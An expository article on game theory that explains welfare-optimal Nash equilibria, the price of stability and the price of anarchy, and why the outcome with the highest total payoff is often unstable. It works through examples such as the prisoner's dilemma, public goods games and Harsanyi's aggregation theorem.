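# Equilibria that maximise total payoff, and why the best total is often unstable

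## Games, equilibria and total payoff

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. The total payoff of an outcome, which economists also call its social welfare, is the sum of what all the participants get. An outcome is an equilibrium if no participant could do better by acting differently while the others act as before. Many games have several equilibria with different totals, and the one with the highest total is called the best equilibrium, or welfare-optimal equilibrium. Its total may still be lower than that of the optimum, the outcome with the highest total in the game, because at the optimum some participant could often do better by acting differently.

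Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) point out in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* that if every equilibrium comes close to the optimum, there is little to gain from controlling what people do. This matters for the Internet, where it is hard to impose an optimal solution on all users.

### Players, strategies and outcomes

Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Setting and equilibria*, describe a finite game by its set of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a payoff function. The players move once and at the same time. An outcome is a combination of actions, one for each player. Each player's payoff function assigns a number to every outcome, and higher numbers are better for that player. In some applications, such as road traffic, it is more natural to give each player a cost, such as minutes of travel, so that lower numbers are better.

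A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action. A pure strategy is to take one action for certain, and a mixed strategy is to draw an action at random, with a set probability for each action and independently of the other players. When players mix, their payoffs are expected payoffs, calculated by multiplying the payoff in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and summing over all outcomes.

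Write s for a list of strategies, one per player, and u₁(s), …, uₙ(s) for the payoffs of the n players. The total payoff is

W(s) = u₁(s) + u₂(s) + … + uₙ(s).

The optimum is the outcome with the highest W, whether or not any player would deviate from it. In a unilateral deviation, one player changes strategy while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a list of independently chosen strategies from which no player gains by a unilateral deviation. Checking each player's pure deviations is enough to identify an equilibrium, because the payoff from a mixed deviation is an average of the payoffs from pure ones and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

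Nash equilibria are named after the mathematician John Nash. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. Mixing is necessary in rock-paper-scissors, for example, because at least one player would want to switch from any pure outcome. The game's only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability one third.

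The definition of equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone, so two players in an equilibrium might both gain by changing together. It also assumes that players choose independently, which excludes arrangements where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known example of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026). Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

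| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The total payoff is 1.2 if both players cooperate, 1.0 if exactly one does and 0.4 if neither does. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total, but it is unstable because either player can raise their own payoff from 0.6 to 1 by defecting. Defecting against a defector also gives a higher payoff, 0.2 instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so no one cooperates in equilibrium, even some of the time. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it has the lowest total of the four outcomes. Each player considers only their own gain and ignores the loss they cause the other, and economists call this loss an externality.

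With a single equilibrium, the best one and the worst one are the same. A slightly larger game is needed to pull them apart.

### A game with a good, a bad and a worse equilibrium

Two players each choose A, B or C. If both choose A they get 5 each, if both choose B they get 3 each, and if both choose C they get 1 each. If one chooses B and the other chooses A, the player who chose B gets 6 and the other gets 0. Any other pair of choices gives both players 0.

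| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The optimum is (A, A), with a total of 10. It is unstable, because either player can get 6 instead of 5 by switching to B. The resulting outcome, B against A, is also unstable, because the player still on A gets 0 and would get 3 by switching to B.

At (B, B), a player who switches to A or C drops from 3 to 0, so this is an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 6. At (C, C), a player who switches to A or B drops from 1 to 0, so this is also an equilibrium, with a total of 2. Both players would get three times as much at (B, B), but neither can get there alone. In the remaining pure outcomes, one player chooses C and the other chooses A or B. Both get 0, and the player who chose A or B could get 1 by switching to C, so none of these outcomes is an equilibrium.

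There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Suppose the other player chooses B with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. Then B gives an average payoff of 3p, C gives 1 − p, and A gives 0. A player is willing to mix B and C only if they give the same average payoff, which requires 3p = 1 − p, or p = 1/4. If both players choose B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4, each expects 3/4 from B or C and 0 from A, so neither gains by deviating. The expected total is only 1.5 because the players choose different strategies with probability 6/16, and then both get nothing. B is the better strategy but gets the smaller probability because p must make the *other* player indifferent, and a higher chance of B would make B more attractive than C.

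These three are the only equilibria. B gives a higher payoff than A against A (6 to 5) and against B (3 to 0), and the same payoff against C. A could be a best response only if the other player were certain to choose C, but then C gives 1 and A gives 0. So A never appears in an equilibrium. Between B and C, a player does best by matching the other player if that player's choice is certain, and mixing is optimal only when the other player chooses B with probability p = 1/4.

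| Strategies | Total payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 10 | No |
| Both on B | 6 | Yes, the best equilibrium |
| Both on C | 2 | Yes |
| Both mix B (1/4) and C (3/4) | 1.5 | Yes, the worst equilibrium |

### The price of stability and the price of anarchy

Two ratios measure how far equilibria fall short of the optimal total payoff. The price of stability is the optimal total divided by the total at the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is the optimal total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the game above, the price of stability is 10/6, about 1.67, and the price of anarchy is 10/1.5, about 6.67. In the prisoner's dilemma, both are 1.2/0.4 = 3.

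Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the price of anarchy in a 1999 conference paper, whose journal version is *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009). It was originally called the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou introduced the present name in 2001. Schulz and Stier-Moses first studied the ratio for the best equilibrium in *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks* (2003). Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named that ratio the price of stability in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (2004).

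Anshelevich and colleagues studied the price of stability with computer networks in mind, where a protocol in effect proposes a solution to all users and each of them accepts it or defects. The designer can propose the best equilibrium, and the price of stability measures the loss from having to propose something stable. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to know the loss when nobody coordinates, so they used the worst equilibrium, which gives the price of anarchy. A low price of anarchy is a stronger guarantee than a low price of stability because it holds whichever equilibrium the players reach.

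In games with costs, the optimum is the outcome with the lowest total cost, and the ratio is the equilibrium's total divided by the optimum's, so it is still at least 1. *Inefficiency of Equilibria*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives an example with two drivers. One road always takes 2 minutes, and the other takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If the drivers split up, their total time is 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, the minimum. The driver on the 2-minute road would also need 2 minutes on the other road, so the optimum is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 3/3 = 1. If both take the second road, each needs 2 minutes and neither can save time by switching. This is also an equilibrium, with a total of 4 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos divide the equilibrium's total by the optimum's in games with payoffs too, so their ratios for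 those games are at most 1, and the three-strategy game would have a price of anarchy of 0.15 in their notation.

Both numbers depend on which equilibria we count. If we count only pure equilibria, the price of anarchy of the three-strategy game falls from 6.67 to 10/2 = 5.

Neither ratio has an upper bound that holds for all games. If we replace the 0.2 for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma with a smaller positive number d, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and both ratios become 1.2/(2d). They equal 60 at d = 0.01 and grow without limit as d approaches 0. Researchers therefore look for classes of games, such as those with a particular kind of cost, in which they can prove a bound.

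### Why the optimum can be pure and the best equilibrium always exists

Finding the maximum total payoff never requires considering mixed strategies. As Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, the expected total under any mixture is a weighted average of the totals of pure outcomes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For instance, if both players in the three-strategy game choose A or B with equal probability, the four possible outcomes total 10, 6, 6 and 6, and the average is 7. One can therefore find the optimum by listing the pure outcomes and picking one with the largest total.

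The same shortcut fails for equilibria, because the pure outcomes inside a mixed equilibrium need not be equilibria themselves. In the game of chicken, an example from the Edinburgh slides, two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or go straight. They get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does; if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The pure equilibria have one driver swerving and one going straight, for a total of 9. In the mixed equilibrium each swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then pays (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 2 = 14/3, going straight pays (2/3) × 7 = 14/3 as well, and the total is 28/3, or about 9.33. The mixed equilibrium is the best one here, while in the three-strategy game it was the worst. Both drivers swerve with probability 4/9, giving the optimal total of 12, although neither would swerve if sure that the other would. Counting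 this equilibrium, the price of stability is 12 divided by 28/3, about 1.29; with pure equilibria alone it is 12/9, about 1.33. Roughgarden and Tardos note that researchers usually restrict the price of stability to pure equilibria, since it is unclear how a designer could propose a random draw as a single outcome.

A finite game can have infinitely many equilibria, so the existence of a best one needs proof. In the example of the two drivers, suppose one always takes the road that slows with traffic and the other takes it with probability q. The first driver expects 1 + q minutes, which is never more than the 2 minutes on the fixed road. The other driver needs 2 minutes on either road and so has no reason to change q. Every q from 0 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium, with an expected total of 3 + q minutes. The lowest total is 3, at q = 0. If q = 0 were not an equilibrium, the totals could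 get arbitrarily close to 3 without reaching it, and no equilibrium would be best.

Some equilibrium always attains the highest total that equilibria can approach. The argument uses a step in Nash's proof, which shows that the limit of a sequence of equilibria is itself an equilibrium. If it were not, some player could gain a definite amount by deviating at the limit. Expected payoffs change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, so the player would also gain from the same deviation at equilibria close enough to the limit, which is impossible. Some sequence of equilibria has totals that approach the highest total. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a subsequence converges. Its limit is an equilibrium, and because W also changes continuously with the probabilities, the limit attains the highest total.

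In two-player games, the search can be narrowed further to *extreme* equilibria, those that are not weighted averages of other equilibria. *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2017) proves that at least one of them always attains the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. In the two-road example, q = 0 and q = 1 are extreme and everything between them is a weighted average of the two, so checking those two is enough.

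Several equilibria may tie for the highest total. In chicken, both pure equilibria total 9, because swapping the drivers turns one into the other. Nehzati (2026), in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, proved that such ties are exceptional in broad classes of games with smooth payoffs and continuously variable strategies, so a best pure equilibrium, if one exists, is typically unique. The theorem does not cover finite games such as chicken, but a small change in payoffs breaks the tie there too. Adding 0.01 to one driver's payoff in one of the two equilibria leaves both as equilibria, with totals of 9.01 and 9.

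## Why the outcome with the highest total can be unstable

An outcome is an equilibrium if no player can raise their own payoff by deviating alone, and the optimum is the outcome with the highest total payoff. A player may gain by deviating from the optimum even though this lowers the total, so the optimum may not be an equilibrium.

### The deviator's gain and the harm to the others

Suppose the players are at an outcome s, and player i alone changes strategy, which leads to the outcome s′. Because W is a sum over players, its change has two parts:

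W(s′) − W(s) = [uᵢ(s′) − uᵢ(s)] + Σⱼ [uⱼ(s′) − uⱼ(s)],

where j runs over all the other players. The first part is the deviator's own gain and the second is the externality.

No deviation from the optimum can raise W, so if a player gains by deviating, the others together must lose at least as much. The loss equals the gain only if the deviation leads to another optimum. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, where every outcome totals zero, so one player gains what the other loses.

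In the prisoner's dilemma, when one player defects from mutual cooperation, that player gains 0.4 and the other loses 0.6, so the total falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The other player then gains 0.2 by defecting too, but the first defector loses 0.8, and the total falls to 0.4. A player who then returned to cooperation alone would lose 0.2, although the other would gain 0.8.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, divide the deviator's gain by the fall in W and call the ratio the *appeal factor* of the deviation. For the first defection in the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.4/0.2 = 2. A low appeal factor does not make the optimum stable, since any gain is a reason to deviate, and it does not limit how far the total can fall afterwards. In an example from Zhang (2024), in *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, two players get 100 each at the optimum, and either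 can get 102 by a deviation that leaves the other with 0. The deviator gains 2 and the total falls by 98, so the appeal factor is about 0.02. The best equilibrium gives the players 3 and 1, so the price of stability is 200/4 = 50. Apt and Schäfer show that for any positive appeal factor and any price of stability above 1, some version of the prisoner's dilemma has both.

The players' incentives alone do not determine whether an equilibrium is worse than the optimum. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) separates out the *nonstrategic* part of each player's payoff, which depends only on what the others do. Games that differ only in this part have the same equilibria, because no player can influence their own nonstrategic part, but they can have very different totals. Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0.8 less whenever the other cooperates. Defecting instead of cooperating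 still gains a player 0.4 if the other cooperates and 0.2 if the other defects, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But defecting now never harms the other player. Mutual cooperation totals −0.4, a lone defection 0.2 and mutual defection 0.4, so the equilibrium is also the optimum.

### A public goods game

In a public goods game, each of n players chooses how much of their money to put into a common project. The organiser multiplies the contributions by a factor M and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Each unit contributed therefore returns M/n to every player. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, call this the marginal per capita return. If M is greater than 1, every contribution raises the total payoff. If M/n is less than 1, the contributor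 gets back less than they put in. When both are true, the total is highest if everyone contributes everything, but the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

The experiment in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used groups of four players with 20 units each and multiplied contributions by 1.6, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each player. The payoffs below are for players who contribute either everything or nothing.

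| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who stops contributing keeps 20 units and loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 from the project, a gain of 12. The other three lose 8 each, 24 together, so the total falls by 12. The player's gain is the same however many others contribute, because the return on a unit does not depend on the other contributions. Every player therefore does best by contributing nothing, and all four end up with 20 instead of 32. The price of stability is 128/80 = 1.6, which equals the factor M.

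This prediction assumes that players care only about their own money. In experiments by Alsobay and colleagues with 7,100 people in groups of 2 to 20, players who could not punish each other contributed 73% of their money on average. The conditions varied widely, and in some of them players could talk to each other.

### How the temptation changes with more players

The effect of adding players depends on whether the factor M or the return M/n stays fixed. In the table, one player keeps 20 units while everyone else contributes.

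| Players | Factor fixed at 1.6: gain | Factor fixed at 1.6: fall in W | Return fixed at 0.4: gain | Return fixed at 0.4: fall in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 12 | 12 | 780 |

If the factor M stays fixed as the group grows, each contribution adds the same amount to the group's total but is split among more people, so the contributor gets back less of it. The gain from keeping 20 units therefore approaches 20, while the fall in W stays at 12. Apt and Schäfer give the appeal factor for n players as (1 − M/n)/(M − 1), which rises from 1 with four players to about 1.64 with a hundred.

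With a fixed return, each new player also benefits from every contribution. A player who keeps the money still gains 12, but the harm to the others grows, so the appeal factor drops to 0.2 with ten players and about 0.015 with a hundred. Apt and Schäfer find the same decline in an n-player prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs the cooperator c and gives b to every other player. A public goods game with a fixed return has this form, with c = 0.6 and b = 0.4 for each unit contributed.

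The optimum remains unstable even though the appeal factor falls, because the deviator still gains 12. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes a game with a return of 0.3 and groups of 10 or 100. The equilibrium is to contribute nothing at either group size, but the price of stability, which is the ratio of the highest total payoff to the equilibrium total, is 3 for the small groups and 30 for the large ones.

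### Small deviations in smooth games

In the public goods game, a player who keeps half as much gains half as much and lowers W by half as much. In many other games, payoffs follow a curve, and a small deviation affects the deviator's payoff very differently from W.

Suppose each player i chooses a number xᵢ, such as a quantity to produce. The *private marginal benefit* ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which player i's own payoff changes as xᵢ increases. The *social marginal benefit* is the rate at which W changes:

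∂W/∂xᵢ = ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ,

where j again runs over the other players. If xᵢ is not at the end of its range, the private marginal benefit must be zero in an equilibrium and the social marginal benefit must be zero at the optimum. Both can be zero at once only if a small change in xᵢ has no net effect on the others. If increasing xᵢ harms the others at the optimum, player i's private marginal benefit there is positive and equal to the marginal harm, so player i gains by increasing xᵢ. Pigou's and Braess's road networks have this structure, with delay to other drivers as the harm, and a tax equal to the marginal harm would make the two benefits equal.

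Apt and Schäfer consider a shared resource, such as a pasture. Each player takes a fraction xᵢ and gets xᵢ(1 − t), where t is the fraction the players take in total, or 0 if t is more than 1. The total payoff W = t(1 − t) is highest at t = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Suppose two players take 1/4 each, and one of them takes an extra amount d. The deviator gains d/4 − d², the other loses d/4, and W falls by d². With d = 0.01, the gain is 0.0024 and the fall in W is 0.0001, so the appeal factor (their ratio) is 24. With d = 0.001, it is 249. It grows without limit as d shrinks, because W is flat at its highest point while the deviator's payoff is still rising. Even a player who gave some weight to W alongside their own payoff would therefore take slightly too much. Apt and Schäfer prove the same for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output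 rises.

In the best pure equilibrium of the pasture game, both players take 1/3 and the total payoff W is 2/9, so the price of stability is 9/8. With n players, each takes 1/(n + 1), and the price of stability is about 3 for ten players. At the two-player equilibrium, a small change in what one player takes barely affects that player's own payoff. If one player took 0.01 less, their payoff would fall by 0.0001 and the other's would rise by about 0.0033. If both took 0.01 less, each would gain about 0.003. Neither does, because taking less lowers a player's own payoff and benefits only the other.

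### Dubey's theorem

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other outcome gives some player more without giving another less. The optimum is always Pareto-efficient, since otherwise another outcome would have a higher W. An equilibrium that is not Pareto-efficient, like the one in the pasture game, therefore has a lower total than the optimum.

Dubey (1986), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that inefficient equilibria are typical of smooth games. The theorem covers games with two or more players whose payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, so that their slopes and curvatures change without jumps. Each player chooses from a bounded set, such as an interval or the set of all probability distributions over some actions. Almost all such games have finitely many equilibria, and any equilibrium in which no player's strategy is a vertex, or corner, of their strategy set is Pareto-inefficient.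 "Almost all" means an open and dense set of games, so an arbitrarily small change in payoffs is enough to get out of the exceptions, and sufficiently small changes after that do not lead back into them.

The proof works by counting equations and unknowns. If two players each choose a number from a range, then at an equilibrium away from the ends of the ranges, neither player's payoff changes at the margin when they adjust their own choice. This gives two equations in two unknowns, which typically have isolated solutions. For the equilibrium to be Pareto-efficient as well, at least one player's choice must have no marginal effect on the other player's payoff. This adds a third equation, and three equations in two unknowns have a common solution only by coincidence.

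Dubey's 1983 working paper of the same title includes an example with two players who choose x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The players could be two flatmates, one controlling the heating and the other the lighting. Each has a favourite pair of settings, and their loss is the squared distance from it. Suppose the first flatmate's favourite is (0.2, 0.8) and the second's is (0.6, 0.4). In equilibrium each chooses their own favourite for the setting they control, which gives (0.2, 0.4) and a loss of 0.16 each. At the midpoint between their favourites, (0.4, 0.6), each would lose only 0.08. The equilibrium would be efficient if they agreed exactly about the heating or the lighting, but any disagreement about both, however small, makes it inefficient.

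The theorem also applies to finite games with mixed strategies, where the vertices are the pure strategies. An equilibrium in which every player mixes is typically inefficient. In chicken, for example, each driver gets 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium but would get 6 if both swerved. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because any outcome that gives one player more gives the other less.

The theorem does not apply to pure equilibria of finite games, because every player is at a vertex. Some pure equilibria are inefficient, such as mutual defection. Others are efficient but do not maximise total payoff. In chicken, the driver who goes straight gets 7 and would get less in any other outcome, so the equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, but its total is 9, and the highest possible total is 12.

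### Games in which the optimum is an equilibrium

The optimum is stable if every deviation that benefits the deviator also raises W, because no deviation from the optimum can raise W. The simplest case is a game with common payoffs, in which every outcome gives all players equal payoffs. Each player then gets W/n, so the outcome that is best for the group is also best for each player.

Some games without common payoffs have a *potential function*, which changes by exactly the deviator's own gain or loss whenever one player deviates. An outcome with the highest potential is an equilibrium, because a profitable deviation would raise the potential further. The optimum is therefore stable if the potential is also highest there, but otherwise it may not be. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential function equal to 0 for mutual cooperation, 0.4 for a lone defection and 0.6 for mutual defection.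 It rises with each defection, while W falls.

Potential and total payoff W rise and fall together if all payoffs come from pairs of players and both members of a pair always get the same amount. When one player deviates, only that player's pairs are affected, and the partners together gain or lose exactly what the deviator does. W therefore changes by twice as much as the deviator's payoff, so W/2 is a potential function.

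In the Max-k-Cut game, for example, the players are the points of a network. Each chooses one of k colours and gets 1 for every neighbour with a different colour. In *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, Gogoi (2026) interprets the players as radio transmitters that choose channels to avoid interference from their neighbours. If three mutual neighbours have the same colour, each gets 0. If one of them switches to another colour, that player gets 2 and the other two get 1 each, so W rises by 4, twice the deviator's gain. Whenever a single player switches, W changes by twice the change in that player's payoff, so every optimum is an equilibrium. With three or more colours, however, a group of players can sometimes gain by switching together.

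There can also be equilibria with a lower total. Suppose four players in a ring each choose one of two colours. If the colours alternate, each player gets 2 and the total is 8. If the colours run red, red, blue, blue around the ring, each player has one neighbour of each colour and gets 1 with either choice, so this is an equilibrium with a total of 4.

The same reasoning applies to *hedonic games*, in which players divide themselves into groups and care only about who is in their own group. In an additively separable hedonic game, each player assigns a number to every other player and gets the sum of the numbers for the members of their group. If every two players assign each other the same number, the division with the highest total is always an equilibrium, a result that *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) credits to Bogomolnaia and Jackson.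 Without this symmetry there may be no stable division. Suppose Ann gets 1 from being with Bob, and Bob gets −2 from being with Ann. The total is highest when they are apart, but Ann then gains 1 by joining Bob, which lowers his payoff by 2, so he leaves.

In *Contribution Games in Networks* (Anshelevich and Hoefer, 2010), players divide a limited amount of effort among projects with their neighbours, and both partners get the same reward from a project. W/2 is again a potential function, so the price of stability is 1, but the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large. Suppose four players stand in a line with one unit of effort each, and a project's reward depends on the smaller of its two contributions. Each unit of that smaller contribution is worth 100 to each partner in the middle project and 1 to each partner in the two outer ones. The total is highest, at 200, when the two middle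 players work together. If everyone works on the outer projects instead, the total is 4, but neither middle player gains by switching alone, because the middle project yields nothing until both contribute.

A potential function that follows the total is enough to make the best outcome an equilibrium, but it isn't necessary. *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (Bavly, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) studies players who look for a prize in one of several places, each with some private information about where it is. Success is measured by the value to society of finding the prize, which does not depend on how many players find it. The paper proves that some equilibrium is best for society if each player ranks places by expected value in the same order as society does, and always prefers searching any place alone to searching another place with company or not searching at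 all.

The proof starts from a plan that is best for society and lets players make profitable changes one at a time. Bavly and colleagues show that there is always a sequence of such changes that ends in an equilibrium. The social value never falls along the way. It doesn't fall when a player leaves a place that someone else is also searching, and a player who is searching a place alone will leave it only for an empty place that is worth at least as much to society.

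If the second condition fails, every equilibrium can be worse for society than some other outcome. Suppose the prize is in one place with probability 2/3 and in another with probability 1/3. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and two players who both find it get 0.8 each. Searching the likelier place together gives each player (2/3) × 0.8 ≈ 0.53, while switching to the other place gives only 1/3. Both therefore search the likelier place and find the prize with probability 2/3, although they would be certain to find it if they split up. Their total payoff W is about 1.07 when they search together and 1 when they split up, so the equilibrium has the higher W even though it is worse for society.

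## What adding up payoffs assumes

The total payoff W counts one unit of payoff as equally valuable whoever gets it. Nash equilibrium does not require comparing payoffs between players, because each player compares only their own payoffs from different strategies. Changing the unit of one player's payoffs can therefore change which equilibrium has the highest total without changing the equilibria.

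### Changing one player's unit

Suppose two players each choose Left or Right, and get nothing unless they choose the same.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose Left, and also for both to choose Right, because a player who switches alone gets 0. The totals are 6 for Left and 5 for Right, so Left is the best equilibrium. If we triple the column player's payoffs, the two equilibria pay (5, 3) and (2, 9). Both are still equilibria, because a player who switches alone still gets 0, but the totals are now 8 and 11, so Right is the best equilibrium.

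There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the row player chooses Left with probability 3/4 and the column player with probability 2/7. Tripling the column player's payoffs doesn't change these probabilities, because it multiplies the payoffs from Left and Right by the same number. The mixed equilibrium has the lowest total in both versions.

In any game, multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number preserves every equilibrium, and so does adding an amount that depends only on what the others do. Tewolde (2021) proved in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that no other rule for converting payoffs one at a time preserves the equilibria of every game. For example, squaring the column player's payoffs keeps them in the same order, so both pure equilibria remain. But in the mixed equilibrium, the row player must choose Left with probability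 9/10 instead of 3/4.

The unit of payoff is often arbitrary because payoffs describe preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we assign 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry gets 0.7. Economists call such numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If we had assigned 3 to a banana, a strawberry would get 2.1, and the numbers would describe the same preferences.

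Rescaling can also change which outcome is optimal. If we triple the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, with a total of 0.8. Mutual cooperation totals 2.4, but the total is 3 if only the row player defects, so that outcome becomes the optimum. The price of anarchy rises from 3 to 3.75. In a similar example in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026), tripling one player's payoffs raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8.

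### The highest minimum and the highest product

Two common alternatives to the sum are the egalitarian rule, which picks the equilibrium whose worst-off player gets the most, and the Nash product, which multiplies the players' payoffs. The table shows how the pure equilibria of the Left–Right game compare under all three rules. The mixed equilibrium comes last under every rule.

| Column player's payoffs | Both Left | Both Right | Highest sum | Highest minimum | Highest product |
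|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 1 | 2, 3 | Left (6 to 5) | Right (2 to 1) | Right (6 to 5) |
| Tripled | 5, 3 | 2, 9 | Right (11 to 8) | Left (3 to 2) | Right (18 to 15) |
| Raised by 10 | 5, 11 | 2, 13 | Left (16 to 15) | Left (5 to 2) | Left (55 to 26) |

Tripling one player's payoffs reverses the choice under the sum and under the egalitarian rule, in opposite directions. It cannot change the choice under the Nash product, because it multiplies every product by 3. Adding 10 to the column player's payoffs cannot change the choice under the sum, because every total rises by 10, but it reverses the choice under the other two rules.

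Adding up payoffs therefore requires that players' gains are comparable, while the egalitarian rule requires that their payoff levels are. Harsanyi (2008) draws this distinction in the encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, where he imagines having a spare concert ticket and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. That is a question about gains, and it can have an answer even if we cannot tell which friend is happier overall.

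The Nash product avoids comparing units, which is useful when people report their own payoffs. Pagano and Schlenga point out that nobody can gain more influence over the outcome by "naming the bigger number". But the product needs a meaningful zero, and it makes little sense with negative payoffs, since two negative numbers have a positive product. In hedonic games, where players form groups, the payoff from being alone is a natural zero.

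Shilov and colleagues choose a baseline outcome and multiply the players' gains over it. They build on classical results in social choice theory, which show that a weighted product of these gains is the natural form if rescaling any player's payoffs must not change how outcomes rank. The results also assume that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher, that small payoff changes do not reverse a strict ranking, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends on no other outcome except possibly one reference point. In the prisoner's dilemma, with 0 as the baseline, the product is 0.36 for mutual cooperation and 0.04 for mutual defection. The ratio is 9, and tripling one player's payoffs does not change it.

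*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) uses one formula for both rules, which applies a function to each player's payoff, multiplies by a weight for that player and adds the results. Leaving payoffs unchanged gives the sum, and taking their logarithms gives the product. In the sum, tripling a player's payoffs has the same effect as giving that player a weight of 3. If the row player's weight is 1, both on Left is best when the column player's weight is below 1.5, and both on Right is best when it is above 1.5.

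### Payoffs in money or time

If all payoffs are in dollars, they have a common unit, and tripling one player's payoffs would misstate the amounts. If players can also pay each other, a higher total can be better for everyone. Suppose the original payoffs in the Left–Right game are in dollars, and the row player promises to pay the column player $2.50 if both choose Left. The row player then ends up with $2.50 and the column player with $3.50, compared with $2 and $3 on Right. Any payment between $2 and $3 leaves both better off than they would be on Right.

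If players cannot pay each other, the argument for adding up payoffs is weaker, because an extra dollar may matter much more to a poor player than to a rich one. Travel times are also in a common unit, but drivers cannot transfer minutes to each other. Adding up travel times treats a minute lost by someone on the way to hospital the same as a minute lost by a tourist.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

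Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that supports adding up utilities even when they are not in money. It is about how to rank lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, by how good they are overall. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so it can be expressed in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.
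2. The overall ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

The overall ranking therefore orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights. The original version, which Mongin (1994) summarises, required only that two lotteries be equally good overall if everyone is indifferent between them. This still implies a weighted sum, but the weights need not be positive.

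Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the result for two people. Let Ann's and Bob's utilities run from 0 to 1, and let V(a, b) be the overall value when Ann gets a and Bob gets b, with V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. The first gives either (a, b) or (0, 0), and the second gives either (a, 0) or (0, b). In both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Each of them is therefore indifferent, and by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good overall. Their expected values must be equal, so

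V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

Ann is also indifferent between getting a for certain and getting 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, the two must be equally good overall, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, which gives

V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1).

The weights are V(1, 0) and V(0, 1), the overall values of giving one person their best outcome and the other their worst. The derivation assumes that every combination of outcomes for Ann and Bob is possible.

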